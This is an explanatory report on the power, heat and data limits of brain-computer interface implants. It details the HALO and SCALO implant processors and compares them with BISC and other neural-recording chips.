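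A larger device in a less delicate place can use more power. *Comparative analysis of energy transfer mechanisms for neural implants* cites a simulation in which a unit in the skull could safely use 75 milliwatts. Serrano-Amenos and colleagues simulated a titanium box in the chest, where surgeons already put pacemakers, and found that it could use between 378 and 538 milliwatts without warming the tissue by more than 2 °C. Their prototype BCI needs about 150 milliwatts, which is too much for the skull unit but well below the chest unit's limit. But a chest unit needs a cable under the skin from head to chest, which makes the surgery longer and adds another part that can break.

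### How firm are the limits?

*ITRUSST consensus on biophysical safety for transcranial ultrasound stimulation* (Aubry, Attali and colleagues, 2025) summarises the international standard for active implants, ISO 14708. Manufacturers can meet its temperature requirement by keeping the implant's surface within 2 °C of normal body temperature (37 °C), keeping the heat dose below a set level, or presenting evidence that the device is safe at a higher temperature.

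The dose is the number of minutes at 43 °C that would do the same damage as the actual heating, and the limit for brain tissue is 2 minutes. By the usual formula, a minute at 39 °C counts as 1/256 of a minute at 43 °C, so tissue at 39 °C would reach the limit after about eight and a half hours. This makes the dose more useful for short bursts of heat, such as those from charging, than for an implant that runs all day.

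Many BCI engineers work to a stricter limit of 1 °C, as *A Multi-Site Accelerator-Rich Processing Fabric for Scalable Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2023) does. In *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues estimate that 1 °C allows about 70 milliwatts for an implant of a few cubic centimetres. They halve this for safety and give about a third of the remaining 35 milliwatts to the radio. On that split, the 1,024-channel implant would have roughly 10 milliwatts for communication and 25 for everything else.

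For flat implants, designers often limit the power per unit of area instead, usually to 40 milliwatts per square centimetre. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* credits this guideline to the biomedical engineer Patrick Wolf. The same figure appears in artificial-heart research from the 1990s, in which researchers implanted heaters next to the lungs and muscles of calves for up to seven weeks, testing 40, 60 and 80 milliwatts per square centimetre. At 80, muscle died as far as 18 millimetres from the heater, but the lung showed no damage because its greater blood flow kept it cooler. The brain also has a rich blood supply, but neurons are unusually sensitive to heat, so neither lung nor muscle is a good stand-in for it.

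*Low-Power Wireless Data Transfer System for Stimulation in an Intracortical Visual Prosthesis* equates a 1 °C rise with 80 milliwatts per square centimetre, twice Wolf's figure for half the warming. For one face of a Utah array measuring four millimetres by four, the limit is 6.4 milliwatts using Wolf's figure, 12.8 using the paper's, and 34 using the model by Kim and colleagues. Geometry probably explains part of the difference, because a small object loses heat in every direction and can run at a higher power density than a large flat one.

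The standard assumes a starting temperature of 37 °C, but Aubry and colleagues cite brain scans with average temperatures from 37.2 to 38.5 °C. Small temperature changes can also affect neurons without injuring them. *Thermal effects on neurons during stimulation of the brain* reports that warming or cooling by 1 °C briefly suppressed or excited neurons while the temperature was changing. An implant that switches a high-power processor on and off could therefore disturb the activity it is recording, even if it stays within the limit.

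The limits are cautious rules of thumb, and nobody has shown that damage starts just above them. With good measurements, a company might justify using two or three times the usual power, but it is very unlikely to justify a hundred times.

### Batteries, wireless power and size

Running the example implant at 35 milliwatts for a day takes

35 milliwatts × 24 hours = 840 milliwatt-hours.

A rechargeable lithium battery of that capacity takes up two or three cubic centimetres, which is a lot of space inside a skull. A smaller battery needs charging more often, and surgeons have to replace it when it wears out. *Real-time Closed Loop Neural Decoding on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2018) describes an implant that ran for about seven hours on a charge while sending raw data. A pacemaker needs much less power, perhaps about one milliwatt.

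Designers can avoid the battery by sending power through the skin from one coil to another. Sen and colleagues give the share of power that arrives as

efficiency ≈ k²Q₁Q₂ ÷ (1 + √(1 + k²Q₁Q₂))²

Here k measures how strongly the coils are linked, and Q₁ and Q₂ measure how little energy each coil wastes. If Q₁ is 100, Q₂ is 50 and k is 0.05, about 57% of the power arrives, and the outside coil has to send 61 milliwatts to deliver 35. If k drops to 0.005, only 3% arrives, and the outside coil has to send 1.2 watts. Because k falls roughly with the cube of the distance, placing the implant a little more than twice as deep causes this drop.

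Some of the power lost on the way to the implant heats the tissue. *HDR-DTCP* (2026), a paper on wireless power for injectable implants, lists two common limits on how much radio power the tissue of the general public may absorb. The US limit is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue, and the international guideline is 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams. Neither directly limits the temperature rise, which engineers have to calculate separately.

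In some designs, supplying power is easier than getting rid of the heat. *Safety Analysis of Metasurface-Based Near-field Wireless Power Transfer System for Deep Implant* (2026) describes a simulated transmitter that stayed within its heating limits while sending 10 watts and delivering 162 milliwatts, more than twice what the skull unit could safely use. A battery-free implant stops working when the user takes the transmitter off, which is inconvenient for typing and could be dangerous for someone who relies on it to control seizures.

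Making a chip smaller makes it easier to implant but reduces the power it can safely use, because it has less area to spread its heat. *MINDFUL* (Eichler, Gilhotra and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, compared 11 implant chips using the limit of 40 milliwatts per square centimetre. BISC's chip covers 144 square millimetres, so it could use up to 58 milliwatts. The study counted only 20 square millimetres for Neuralink's chip, which allows 8 milliwatts for the same 1,024 channels. Neuralink's whole implant is about as big as a large coin and can spread its heat over a wider area, so the real limit is probably higher.

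### Sending raw data or spike counts

The example implant doesn't have to send all 307.2 million bits a second. It could count the spikes on each channel every 20 milliseconds and send each count as an 8-bit number:

1,024 × 50 × 8 = 409,600 bits per second, or about 0.41 million.

That is 750 times less data. According to Sen and colleagues, BISC's radio uses 39 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to send one bit, so the radio power would be:

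Raw data: 307.2 million × 39 picojoules ≈ 12 milliwatts

Spike counts: 0.41 million × 39 picojoules ≈ 0.016 milliwatts

Sending raw data would take slightly more than the 10 milliwatts allowed for communication. It would also require a radio about three times faster than BISC's but just as efficient. Error correction could add 10% to 15% to the data. At the low data rate, a real radio would use more than 0.016 milliwatts because some of its circuits draw power even when it isn't transmitting.

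Bluetooth is far less efficient, at about 10,000 picojoules per bit. It would need 4.1 milliwatts to send the counts and about 3.1 watts to send the raw data. The raw data figure is more than 40 times the 70 milliwatts that Sen and colleagues associate with a 1 °C rise.

Counting spikes takes little power. The 2018 neuromorphic paper estimates about 40 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) per channel for extracting features, or about 0.04 milliwatts for 1,024 channels. The amplifiers and digitisers still have to run on every channel, so the implant's total power falls much less than its radio power.

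The counts leave out the shape of each spike, which can help identify the neuron or type of cell that produced it. They also leave out each spike's timing within the 20 milliseconds, spikes too small to cross the threshold, and the field potentials. Someone moving a cursor may not notice the loss. But a doctor couldn't use the counts to find the fast ripples linked to epilepsy, and a researcher who thought of a better feature years later couldn't calculate it from them.

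Compressing recordings without losing data has limited benefit. Neuralink challenged engineers to shrink its recordings 200-fold this way, so that about 200 million bits a second would fit through a link that carries one million. Sen and colleagues cite a later analysis that puts the limit below tenfold. Much of a recording is random electrical noise, which has no pattern for a compression program to exploit.

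### Where to put the decoder

The implant could also do all the decoding itself and send only the result. For a cursor, sending two 16-bit speeds every 20 milliseconds takes only 1,600 bits per second.

| What the implant sends | Bits per second | Radio power, BISC | Radio power, Bluetooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 307.2 million | 12 mW | 3,072 mW |
| Raw data, compressed tenfold | 30.7 million | 1.2 mW | 307 mW |
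| Spike counts | 0.41 million | 0.016 mW | 4.1 mW |
| Cursor speeds | 1,600 | 0.00006 mW | 0.016 mW |

Whether it makes sense to decode on the implant depends largely on the radio. With a radio like BISC's, most of the power saving comes from switching to spike counts. Decoding on the implant saves at most another 0.016 milliwatts, and the decoder could easily use more than that. With Bluetooth, decoding there saves about 4 milliwatts, enough to justify a simple decoder.

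Updating the decoder is easiest when the implant sends raw data, because engineers can change any step in software and test new methods on old recordings. If the implant sends only spike counts, they can still replace the decoder but can't recover the discarded data. A decoder on the implant is the hardest to change, especially if the chip's designers built one algorithm into its circuits. With such a chip, T15's switch to a transformer might have required another surgery. Recalibration is also awkward, because retraining a decoder requires the neural data that the implant was meant to avoid sending.

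### Which uses need a response within milliseconds?

Sen and colleagues say that a system for movement or speech should respond within about 50 milliseconds to feel natural, and ideally within 10. Eichler and colleagues say that some engineers accept a delay of about 180 milliseconds, the brain's reaction time. The example implant counts spikes in 20-millisecond windows, so a spike at the start of a window waits 20 milliseconds before the implant sends the count, which already exceeds the 10-millisecond target.

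The radio may add more delay. Each set of 1,024 counts contains 8,192 bits, which take about 8 milliseconds to send at one million bits per second but less than a tenth of a millisecond at BISC's full speed. Compression often works better on large blocks of data, but the implant then has to collect the last sample in each block before it can send the first.

Therapies that stimulate the brain at a particular point in a rhythm need the tightest timing. A rhythm of 20 cycles a second repeats every 50 milliseconds, so a pulse that is 12.5 milliseconds late misses its target by a quarter of a cycle. Stopping a seizure also requires a fast response, and the implant has to work while the user is asleep or out of range of other equipment. These needs are the best reasons to put a decoder in the head. Artificial touch also needs a quick response, but its signal starts in sensors outside the body,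 so an external computer can process it.

The adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease described earlier are less demanding because they track the strength of a brain rhythm, which they can average over many cycles.

For communication, an external computer is usually the better choice. T15 waits more than a second for the language models to finalise a sentence, so saving a few milliseconds on radio transmission would make no difference. No current implant could run those models. Even the system that synthesises a voice directly uses computers outside the body to achieve its 10-millisecond delay. A user who already needs a screen or speaker loses little by carrying a processor as well.

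Sen and colleagues go further, calling heavy compression a workaround for inefficient radios. They describe an experimental radio that sends 1.66 billion bits per second at 5.8 picojoules per bit. It could send all of the example implant's raw data using about 1.8 milliwatts. Sen and Chatterjee have a stake in this argument because they have developed other low-power links, but the arithmetic supports it at 1,024 channels. The argument is weaker at a hundred times as many channels, when even this radio would need about 180 milliwatts.

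### Can decoders stay within safe power as channels increase?

Eichler and colleagues examined this for eight wireless chips, including BISC's and Neuralink's, by estimating how each would perform with 1,024 or more channels. If the chips send raw data and their radios keep the same size and efficiency, all eight eventually exceed the safe limit as channels are added. More advanced radio signals, which carry several bits at once, would help somewhat. Medical radios of this kind currently reach about 15% of ideal efficiency. At 20%, the chips could handle about twice as many channels on average, and at 100%, about four times as many.

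The researchers then considered running the decoder on the implant. They took two neural networks designed to turn recordings from the brain's surface into speech and counted the multiplications and additions each would need. Only two of the eight chips had enough power to run the more complex network at 1,024 channels, while five could run the simpler one. For the chips that could run them, the limit averaged about 1,400 channels for the complex network and 1,800 for the simpler one.

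Splitting a network between the implant and a wearable processor raised the limit by about 20% on average for the simple network and not at all for the complex one. The early layers of a network often produce a lot of data, so the implant used the power it saved on computing to transmit that data by radio. To handle 8,192 channels, engineers would have to cut the simple network to about 2% of its full size. Splitting it and using a more modern manufacturing process would raise that only to 6%. Such a small network would probably be much less accurate, though the researchers did not test this.

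These estimates are optimistic in one way, because they leave out the power needed for memory and for moving data around the chip. In large networks, fetching a number from memory often takes more energy than multiplying it. The design also stores the network's settings in read-only memory, which would rule out the recalibration that most users need.

But two other assumptions may make the problem look harder than it is. One is that a network must grow both wider and deeper as channels increase, even though nearby electrodes often record similar activity. The other is that the network must finish a complete calculation for every sample, which allows only half a millisecond at the 2,000 samples a second used for the original speech networks. A decoder working from 20-millisecond spike counts would have 40 times as long and could do the same calculation with far fewer circuits.

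Simple movement decoders already use very little power. *A 6.3-Nanowatt-per-Channel 96-Channel Neural Spike Processor for a Movement-Intention-Decoding Brain-Computer-Interface Implant* (2020) describes a chip that detects spikes, sorts them and decodes movement using 0.61 microwatts (millionths of a watt), not counting the circuits that record the signals. The chip in *A 32-Channel 3.53-μW Per Channel Brain-Machine Interface SoC* (2026) would need about 3.6 milliwatts for 1,024 channels if its power use grew in proportion to the number of channels. In a test with a monkey reaching for targets, its decoder scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. That accuracy may be good enough for some devices, but an external computer can run a larger decoder and switch to a better one later.

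Eichler and colleagues suggest that improving the radio may be a more effective way to handle the next doubling of channels than moving a full neural network into the implant. Their calculations support this for speech, but seizure control differs because it needs only a small decoder and must keep working without outside help.

### The 2025 workshop on computing for brain implants

In April 2025 the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which helps computer scientists plan long-term research, held a two-day workshop on these problems in Washington, DC. Abhishek Bhattacharjee, then at Yale, organised it with Raghavendra Pothukuchi and Nishal Shah. In *Imagining the Future of Brain-Computer Interfacing* (Mackoul, 2026), Bhattacharjee explains that researchers can't design a good computer for a BCI by working on one layer at a time. For example, switching from Bluetooth to BISC's radio changes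 the best place for the decoder.

A central aim was to balance efficiency and flexibility. Gill (2025), in *CCC Announces Upcoming Workshop on Defining the Role of Computing Research*, describes the danger of a "hardware/software lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available equipment rather than because it is the best. Brain implants are especially exposed to this problem because a chip built for one algorithm can use very little power, but researchers may then neglect better algorithms that it can't run. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, has published a similar argument for replacing today's single-purpose BCIs with general-purpose platforms.

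The organisers also wanted standard tests for decoders and hardware. One team may report power per channel for a monkey's arm movements and another may report word errors for a person with ALS, which makes their chips almost impossible to compare. Shah argued that shared datasets and decoding methods would give chip designers a stable target. This would be useful, but a benchmark based on today's decoders could favour them over better ones developed later, so the organisers would need to update it regularly.

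CRA's *Next Steps in Neural Interfaces* lists other goals: a roadmap of future applications and the computing each will need, recommendations for funding research across disciplines, and possibly new material for computer science courses. The organisers invited computer scientists, neurosurgeons, neuroscientists and staff from NSF, NIH and the FDA. Mackoul (2026) reports in *Convening Across Fields to Shape Neural Interface Technology* that a few people with brain implants also took part. They could tell chip designers things that a power budget doesn't include, such as how often they are willing to charge a device.

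CCC promised the full report for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published it yet. The available material is mainly plans from before the workshop and interviews with the organisers. It covers the problems they consider important, but includes no agreed benchmarks, ranking of research priorities or target for how much computing an implant should do.

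## How do processors designed for brain implants work?

Abhishek Bhattacharjee, one of the workshop's organisers, moved from Yale to Princeton in July 2026. His Princeton University profile, *Abhishek Bhattacharjee*, lists research on data-center servers as well as brain implants, and he won the 2023 Maurice Wilkes Award for work on how commercial processors find data in memory. The profile doesn't mention a role in the Expeditions project. At Yale, his group designed HALO, a processor for a single implant, and then SCALO, a network of implants in several parts of the brain. With both designs, the group wanted implants that doctors could reprogram for different patients and that would stay within their power budget.

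### How HALO divides the work

HALO first appeared in 2020, in *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. *Balancing Specialized Versus Flexible Computation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2021 paper by Karageorgos, Sriram and colleagues, describes the same design and sets a limit of 15 milliwatts for the whole implant, less than half of the 34 milliwatts that would warm the brain by 1 °C in the Utah array model. The implant records 96 channels at 30,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, or about 46 million bits a second. The amplifiers and digitisers use about 3 milliwatts, which leaves 12 for the processor and radio.

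A general-purpose processor can do any calculation, but it has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it and move the data into place before doing any arithmetic. These steps often use far more energy than the arithmetic. Engineers can avoid them by building a chip whose circuits do one fixed calculation, but that chip can't switch to a better algorithm later, and a patient with two conditions might need two chips.

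HALO's designers broke each task into steps and built an accelerator for each step. An accelerator is a circuit that does one kind of computation with less energy or time than a general-purpose processor. Switches connect the accelerators in different orders, called pipelines. For example, one accelerator measures the strength of each frequency in a signal, and HALO can use it to look for either a seizure or an attempt to move. A small general-purpose processor, the microcontroller, sets the switches and adjusts each accelerator. Data then passes straight from one accelerator to the next. The microcontroller can also run calculations that have no accelerator, but much more slowly.

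HALO performs five tasks: detecting spikes, compressing recordings, encrypting them, predicting seizures and detecting intended movement. It can detect spikes in two ways and compress recordings in three, so a doctor or technician can choose from eight pipelines. The choice can matter because compression varied by up to 40% between algorithms and brain regions.

### Following a seizure through HALO

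Suppose a man with epilepsy has electrodes near where his seizures start. The digitiser's samples go to three accelerators at once. One calculates a Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency. Another calculates cross-correlation, which measures how closely each pair of channels rises and falls together. The third is a filter that keeps only a chosen band of frequencies. Their outputs are the features x₁, x₂ and so on.

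The next accelerator is a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that adds the features up with different weights:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights, w, and the constant, b, using recordings with known seizure times. The last accelerator checks whether the score has passed a threshold. If it has, the microcontroller can make the electrodes stimulate the brain.

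*HALO*, a 2023 update by Karageorgos, Sriram and colleagues, lists the clock speed and estimated power of each accelerator. A clock speed of one megahertz (MHz) means a million steps a second.

| Accelerator | Clock speed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | 15.7 MHz | 1.01 mW |
| Cross-correlation | 85 MHz | 4.61 mW |
| Filter | 6 MHz | 0.10 mW |
| SVM | 3 MHz | 0.15 mW |
| Threshold | 16 MHz | 0.01 mW |
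| Total | | 5.88 mW |

Cross-correlation uses almost four fifths of the power because it compares every pair of channels. Doubling the channels from 96 to 192 would raise the number of pairs from 4,560 to 18,336, but it would only double the filter's work, because the filter handles each channel separately.

The different clock speeds are the main reason HALO uses less power than a single-purpose chip. A circuit leaks some power whenever it is on, and it uses more with every tick of its clock. At 6 MHz, the filter leaks 0.066 milliwatts and uses another 0.034 for its work. If the same filter had to share a clock with cross-correlation, it would use

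0.066 + 0.034 × (85 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.55 milliwatts,

more than five times as much, to produce the same output. Doing this calculation for all five accelerators gives about 11.6 milliwatts instead of 5.88. It is a rough estimate, since engineers can pause parts of a circuit that have nothing to do, but it agrees with the designers' finding that HALO uses about half as much power as single-purpose chips. Many of those chips went over the limit.

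The designers also had to connect the accelerators without using much power. In many large chips, each piece of data carries an address that small routers use to direct it. A simple network of this kind would use more than 50 milliwatts. HALO's microcontroller instead sets the route before a pipeline starts. The switches and the buffers between accelerators use 1.1 milliwatts in total.

Rewriting the algorithms saved more power. The usual cross-correlation program collects a whole block of data before processing it in a burst, which requires either a fast clock or a lot of memory. HALO does part of the work as each sample arrives, which cut the accelerator's power by a factor of 2.2.

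To compare HALO with software, Karageorgos and colleagues ran the same tasks on 1 to 64 small general-purpose processors and used the best result for each task. HALO needed 4 to 57 times less power and was the only design that stayed within the limit on all eight pipelines.

They also compared HALO with existing devices. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant handles 8 channels and about 0.02 million bits a second, less than a two-thousandth of HALO's rate. Neuralink's 2019 prototype handled 545 million bits a second but exceeded 15 milliwatts. HALO does better on paper than either, but the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would treat patients. NeuroPace's implant achieved its clinical results at its much lower data rate, and nobody has shown that an implant would stop more seizures by processing 46 million bits a second.

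### How SCALO links several implants

Seizures spread, so a device may need to compare signals from distant parts of the brain and stimulate the next area before the seizure reaches it. SCALO puts a HALO-style processor in each of several implants and adds storage, more accelerators and a radio link between the implants.

The radio link between implants is the main limit on how much data they can share. *A Multi-Site Accelerator-Rich Processing Fabric for Scalable Brain-Computer Interfacing*, an early version of the SCALO paper, describes a link that carries about 7 million bits a second over up to 20 centimetres and uses 1.7 milliwatts. Only one implant can transmit at a time. Eleven implants together record about 506 million bits a second, 72 times what the link can carry. Each implant also has a separate radio that uses 9.2 milliwatts to reach equipment outside the body.

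The designers therefore needed a way to tell whether two signals are similar without sending either one. They used hashes, short codes calculated from longer pieces of data. In most computing, a small change in the data changes the hash completely, but SCALO uses locality-sensitive hashes, which tend to give similar signals the same code.

A simplified example shows how this works. One implant records the samples

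3, 5, 2, −1, −4, −2, 1, 4

The processor compares each sample with the next and writes 1 if the signal falls and 0 if it rises, which gives 0111000. It then counts the pairs of neighbouring digits: 00 twice, 01 once, 10 once and 11 twice. Another implant records the same wave one step later:

0, 3, 5, 2, −1, −4, −2, 1

This gives 0011100. The digits have moved, but the counts are the same, so the two signals get the same hash. SCALO's actual method multiplies longer stretches of signal by random numbers instead of comparing neighbours, then compresses the counts into 8 bits. Each hash covers 120 samples, or four milliseconds of recording, which would take 1,920 bits to send in full.

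When one implant detects a seizure, it broadcasts hashes of the signals involved. The others compare these with their own hashes from the last 100 milliseconds and reply if they find a match. The first implant sends the full signals only after receiving such a reply. The implants that found matches then compare the full signals with their own using dynamic time warping, a slower method that allows one signal to run slightly faster or slower than the other. If this confirms the match, they stimulate the area where the seizure seems to be heading. The whole process has to finish within 10 milliseconds.

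The slow check is necessary because 8 bits allow only 256 different hashes. An implant with 96 electrodes produces at least 2,400 hashes in 100 milliseconds, so if they were evenly spread, about nine would match any broadcast by chance. The check removes these false matches but can't recover a real match that the hashes missed, and a missed match could let a seizure spread untreated. The hash for time warping was more than 90% accurate, while two others were only about 85% accurate.

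Each implant has 128 gigabytes of storage for signals and hashes. At the full recording rate, raw data would fill it in about six hours, after which new data replaces the oldest. The implant can use stored signals to compare a seizure with earlier activity. It can also store templates for spike sorting, which separates the spikes of different neurons.

### Movement and scheduling

SCALO also decodes intended movement from several brain areas, with a time limit of 50 milliseconds. An SVM is easy to divide between implants because its score is a sum. Each implant adds up the terms for its own electrodes and sends this partial result to one implant, which adds the partial results together. Pothukuchi, Sriram and colleagues say in *Distributed Brain–Computer Interfacing With a Networked Multiaccelerator Architecture* that a partial result is about 100 times smaller than the raw data, and that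 splitting an SVM this way does not affect its accuracy.

The Kalman filter is harder to split between implants. In the earlier one-neuron example, calculating the gain meant dividing by a single number. With 384 electrodes, that number becomes a table of 384 × 384 entries. At 16 bits per entry, sending the table between implants would take about a third of a second. Sending one feature per electrode takes less than a millisecond, so SCALO sends the features to one implant and does the whole calculation there.

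A scheduling program decides which accelerators run, on which implants, and when each implant may transmit. The doctor or researcher gives each task a weight, w, for its importance, and the program chooses the number of channels, n, that each task will process. For seizures, it makes

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃

as large as possible, where the three tasks are detecting seizures, comparing hashes and comparing full signals. It also has to keep every implant within its power limit and finish on time. This is possible because SCALO's designers built each accelerator to take a predictable amount of time and power.

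On an ordinary server, finding the best schedule for 11 implants took about two hours. With more than 12, the program hadn't finished after 24 hours. If all the implants are identical, the program can schedule one and copy the result to the others in less than 10 milliseconds. But Pothukuchi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed schedule limits how well the system can adapt. For example, it can't work out a new schedule during an unusual seizure.

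### How well SCALO performs

With the three seizure tasks weighted equally, SCALO processed 506 million bits a second across 11 implants, which is the most those implants can record. For movement, the Kalman filter produced 20 decisions a second from up to 384 electrodes. Each implant could sort 12,250 spikes a second, compared with about 15,000 for leading software on powerful computers outside the body. The implant's sorting accuracy was within 5% of that of an exact comparison.

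Pothukuchi and colleagues compared SCALO, which had 11 processors, with a single HALO processor that had extra storage and wires to all 11 sites. SCALO handled 10 times as much data when detecting seizures, which is roughly what 11 times as many processors should provide. On some other tasks it handled up to 385 times as much, partly because HALO had no suitable accelerator and had to run them on its slow microcontroller.

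A fairer test of hashing used a single processor with all the new accelerators. With hashes, it could compare 250 times as much data and sort 24.5 times as many spikes as without them. Hashing is probably SCALO's most useful idea, since even an implant working alone could benefit from it.

Doctors can also search the stored recordings. SCALO can run about 10 searches a second over the last 100 milliseconds of data if it returns only the signals that match. Returning all the data takes 1.21 seconds because the external radio is slow. The radio also uses so much power that SCALO has to pause its analysis of how seizures spread while it sends recent data to a doctor.

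### What the researchers have built and tested

The designers produced most of these results without a working implant. They used software to estimate a circuit's speed and power from its design, and combined these estimates with models of the radio and storage.

| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| HALO's spike detection and compression | Design estimates; manufactured chips contain these circuits |
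| HALO's seizure pipeline | Design estimates only, as of 2023 |
| Amount of compression in HALO | Recordings from a monkey's motor cortex |
| SCALO's speed and power | Design estimates, plus models of the radio and storage |
| SCALO's handling of seizures | Recordings from one person with epilepsy |
| SCALO's spike sorting | Existing recordings, including some from a rat |

The HALO chips are less than a millimetre across. The group manufactured the microcontroller first and then added some of the accelerators, using a 12-nanometre process, which makes smaller transistors than the 28-nanometre process behind the original estimates. Karageorgos and colleagues give a maximum of 5.0 milliwatts per pipeline for the 12-nanometre version. This matches the most demanding compression pipeline, whose three main accelerators use 4.98 milliwatts in total. The maximum doesn't cover seizure prediction,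 because the new version didn't yet have the Fourier transform, cross-correlation, filter or SVM accelerators.

The monkey was walking on a treadmill, reaching for treats and getting past a moving obstacle. Its recordings are useful for testing compression but can't show how well HALO predicts seizures. The seizure data for SCALO came from a Mayo Clinic patient whose brain activity doctors recorded through 76 electrodes for four days. The researchers divided the electrodes into groups to imitate separate implants. They also raised the sampling rate from 5,000 to 30,000 samples a second by calculating values between the real ones, which tests whether the processor can keep up but adds no new information about the brain.

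One patient's recordings can't establish how often SCALO would miss a seizure in other people. They also can't show whether stimulating the next area would stop a seizure from spreading, because nobody stimulated the patient in response to SCALO's output. Pothukuchi and colleagues planned tests on mice, and according to Blavatnik Awards' *Raghavendra Pradyumna Pothukuchi*, mouse trials at Yale were being planned in 2024.

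Eleven SCALO implants at 15 milliwatts each could use 165 milliwatts in total, which is safe only if they are far enough apart that their heat doesn't build up. Surgeons would also have to place every implant, and the designers call supplying their power an open problem.

### What came after HALO and SCALO

In both designs, the accelerators have a fixed amount of memory, which limits the number of channels they can process. Recording 192 channels at 15,000 samples a second produces as much data as recording 96 at 30,000, but an accelerator built for 96 channels doesn't have enough memory for the other 96. *Swapping-Centric Neural Recording Systems* (2024), from the same group, proposes moving data between the accelerators and the implant's storage when memory runs out. Ordinary computers have done this for decades, and the technique is close to the work that won Bhattacharjee his award.

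The group's 2024 NIH grant pays for a new processor called neuroStream, with work due to continue until March 2029. Like HALO, it will have a microcontroller and accelerators. It will also have a vector engine, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so it should run new algorithms much faster than HALO's microcontroller. Researchers will be able to program it in simplified versions of Python and Octave, languages that many scientists know. This could matter as much as the hardware, because neuroscientists could use the implant's programmability without first learning chip design.

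Bhattacharjee has a separate $89,630 NSF award at Princeton. Many processors save time by predicting what a program will do next, and this project applies similar methods to spikes recorded from mice, sheep and monkeys. NSF expects it to cut the processor's energy use by up to 85% and make the batteries of mouse implants last four times as long. Both figures can be right only if the processor uses almost 90% of the implant's energy, so battery life would increase much less in an implant with a radio that uses a lot of power.

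BrainScan may also be related to HALO. Its main chip, BrainCore, uses several accelerators with separate clocks, as HALO does. The public summary names neither the researchers nor their university, so it is unclear whether BrainScan is a competing project or the same group's next step. NSF is providing up to $1.4 million for it, less than a tenth of Princeton's Expeditions award, and the project runs until September 2028.

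BrainScan is meant to be portable equipment for neuroscience experiments that lets animals move around without a cable. It should process about 100 million bits a second using less than one watt. That is roughly twice HALO's data rate, but BrainScan could use up to 67 times HALO's power budget, which is far too much for a device inside the head. The researchers plan a pilot study in rodents, and they will lend the system to other laboratories and share its circuit-board designs and software. If that works, BrainScan could give many groups a common platform years before a similar processor is ready for patients.

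Bhattacharjee still follows HALO's basic idea. His October abstract for Mind in Vitro describes a flexible system of accelerators for treating several disorders.

### How other groups approach the problem

BISC, Columbia's single-chip implant, concentrates its channels in one place, while SCALO would spread them across several implants. BISC is 50 micrometres thick, about as thin as a human hair, according to *A wireless subdural-contained brain-computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (Jung, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Eleven SCALO implants would have 1,056 channels, almost the same number as BISC. BISC is better suited to reading fine detail from one area, such as the part of the cortex that controls speech, while SCALO, if it can be built, would be better suited to following activity across the brain.

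BISC also leaves the difficult decoding to computers outside the head. Columbia researchers have made working implants and tested decoders on the implants' recordings, so BISC is much further along than SCALO.

Other engineers have kept the computing on the chip but reduced how much the chip does. The chip in *A 32-Channel 3.53-μW Per Channel Brain-Machine Interface SoC* does most of its processing only when the signal changes, then detects spikes and decodes movement. It would use about 0.34 milliwatts for 96 channels, and each channel takes up 0.034 square millimetres. This simpler chip would be better for someone who only needs to control a cursor. HALO's designers allowed 12 milliwatts for processing and radio, but their chip can also compress data, encrypt it and look for seizures.

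The most specialised circuits use almost no power. *1024-Channel 0.8V 23.9-nW/Channel Event-based Compute In-memory Neural Spike Detector* (2025) describes one that could monitor 1,024 channels using about 0.024 milliwatts. HALO's spike detector uses nearly as much, about 0.02 milliwatts, for only 96 channels. Replacing it with the more efficient circuit would still save only around a thousandth of HALO's 15-milliwatt power budget. Reducing the power used for cross-correlation by even a tenth would save far more.

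A single-purpose chip can still adapt to each patient. *SPIRIT* (2024) describes one that only predicts seizures but keeps learning from the patient's brain activity, without a doctor labelling the data. This weakens one of the main arguments for HALO, that an implant must be programmable so that doctors can personalise it. However, the SPIRIT chip can't be repurposed to treat a different disorder.

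Engineers can also put the flexible part outside the body. In *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Energy-Efficient Neural Recording in Wireless Implantable BCIs* (2026), a server chooses the sampling rate and spike threshold for each electrode and sends these settings to a small recording unit. The unit takes fewer samples from electrodes that don't need many and transmits only the spikes. The prototype, made largely from standard parts, uses up to 173 milliwatts, so it would need custom chips before anyone could implant it.

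| Design | Channels | Job of the processor | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 96 | Five tasks, eight pipelines | Partial chips by 2023 |
| SCALO | 96 per implant | HALO's tasks, plus comparing brain areas | Simulation |
| BrainScan | Not announced | Many programmable experiments | Funded to 2028, rodent pilot planned |
| BISC | 1,024 | Recording and sending data | Working implants |
| 32-channel chip | 32 | Spikes and movement | Test chip, monkey reaching task |
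| Server-guided recorder | Set by the recording unit | Spikes, with settings from a server | Prototype |

### Is a flexible processor worth the trouble?

Flexibility takes up space on a chip. The microcontroller occupies more than a third of the second HALO chip (297 of 809 units of area). An implant for a patient who needs only one pipeline also contains the accelerators for all the others. If SCALO's accelerators were all switched on but idle, they would leak about 1.3 milliwatts, nearly a tenth of an implant's power budget. Engineers can cut the power to unused circuits, but this adds complexity.

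Testing is probably the bigger drawback. Engineers have to check every accelerator at several speeds, every route between accelerators and every pipeline a doctor might choose. HALO's designers say that sharing accelerators leaves fewer circuits to check than building eight separate chips would. They have also manufactured HALO in stages, starting with the microcontroller alone, so they could verify one part at a time. Both are good ways to make the chip easier to verify, but they don't settle how a company would show that a new pipeline is safe for a patient, since the algorithm could stimulate the brain at the wrong time even if every accelerator works perfectly.

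Medical devices also change slowly. A company that has spent years getting one seizure algorithm approved may see little reason to pay for seven other pipelines. Bhattacharjee's group argues that a patient's needs will change as scar tissue weakens signals, symptoms shift and researchers find better treatments. An implant that lasts ten years may outlast several generations of algorithms, and replacing it means another operation. This seems a good reason to make an implant reprogrammable, but not necessarily to include every task that HALO supports.

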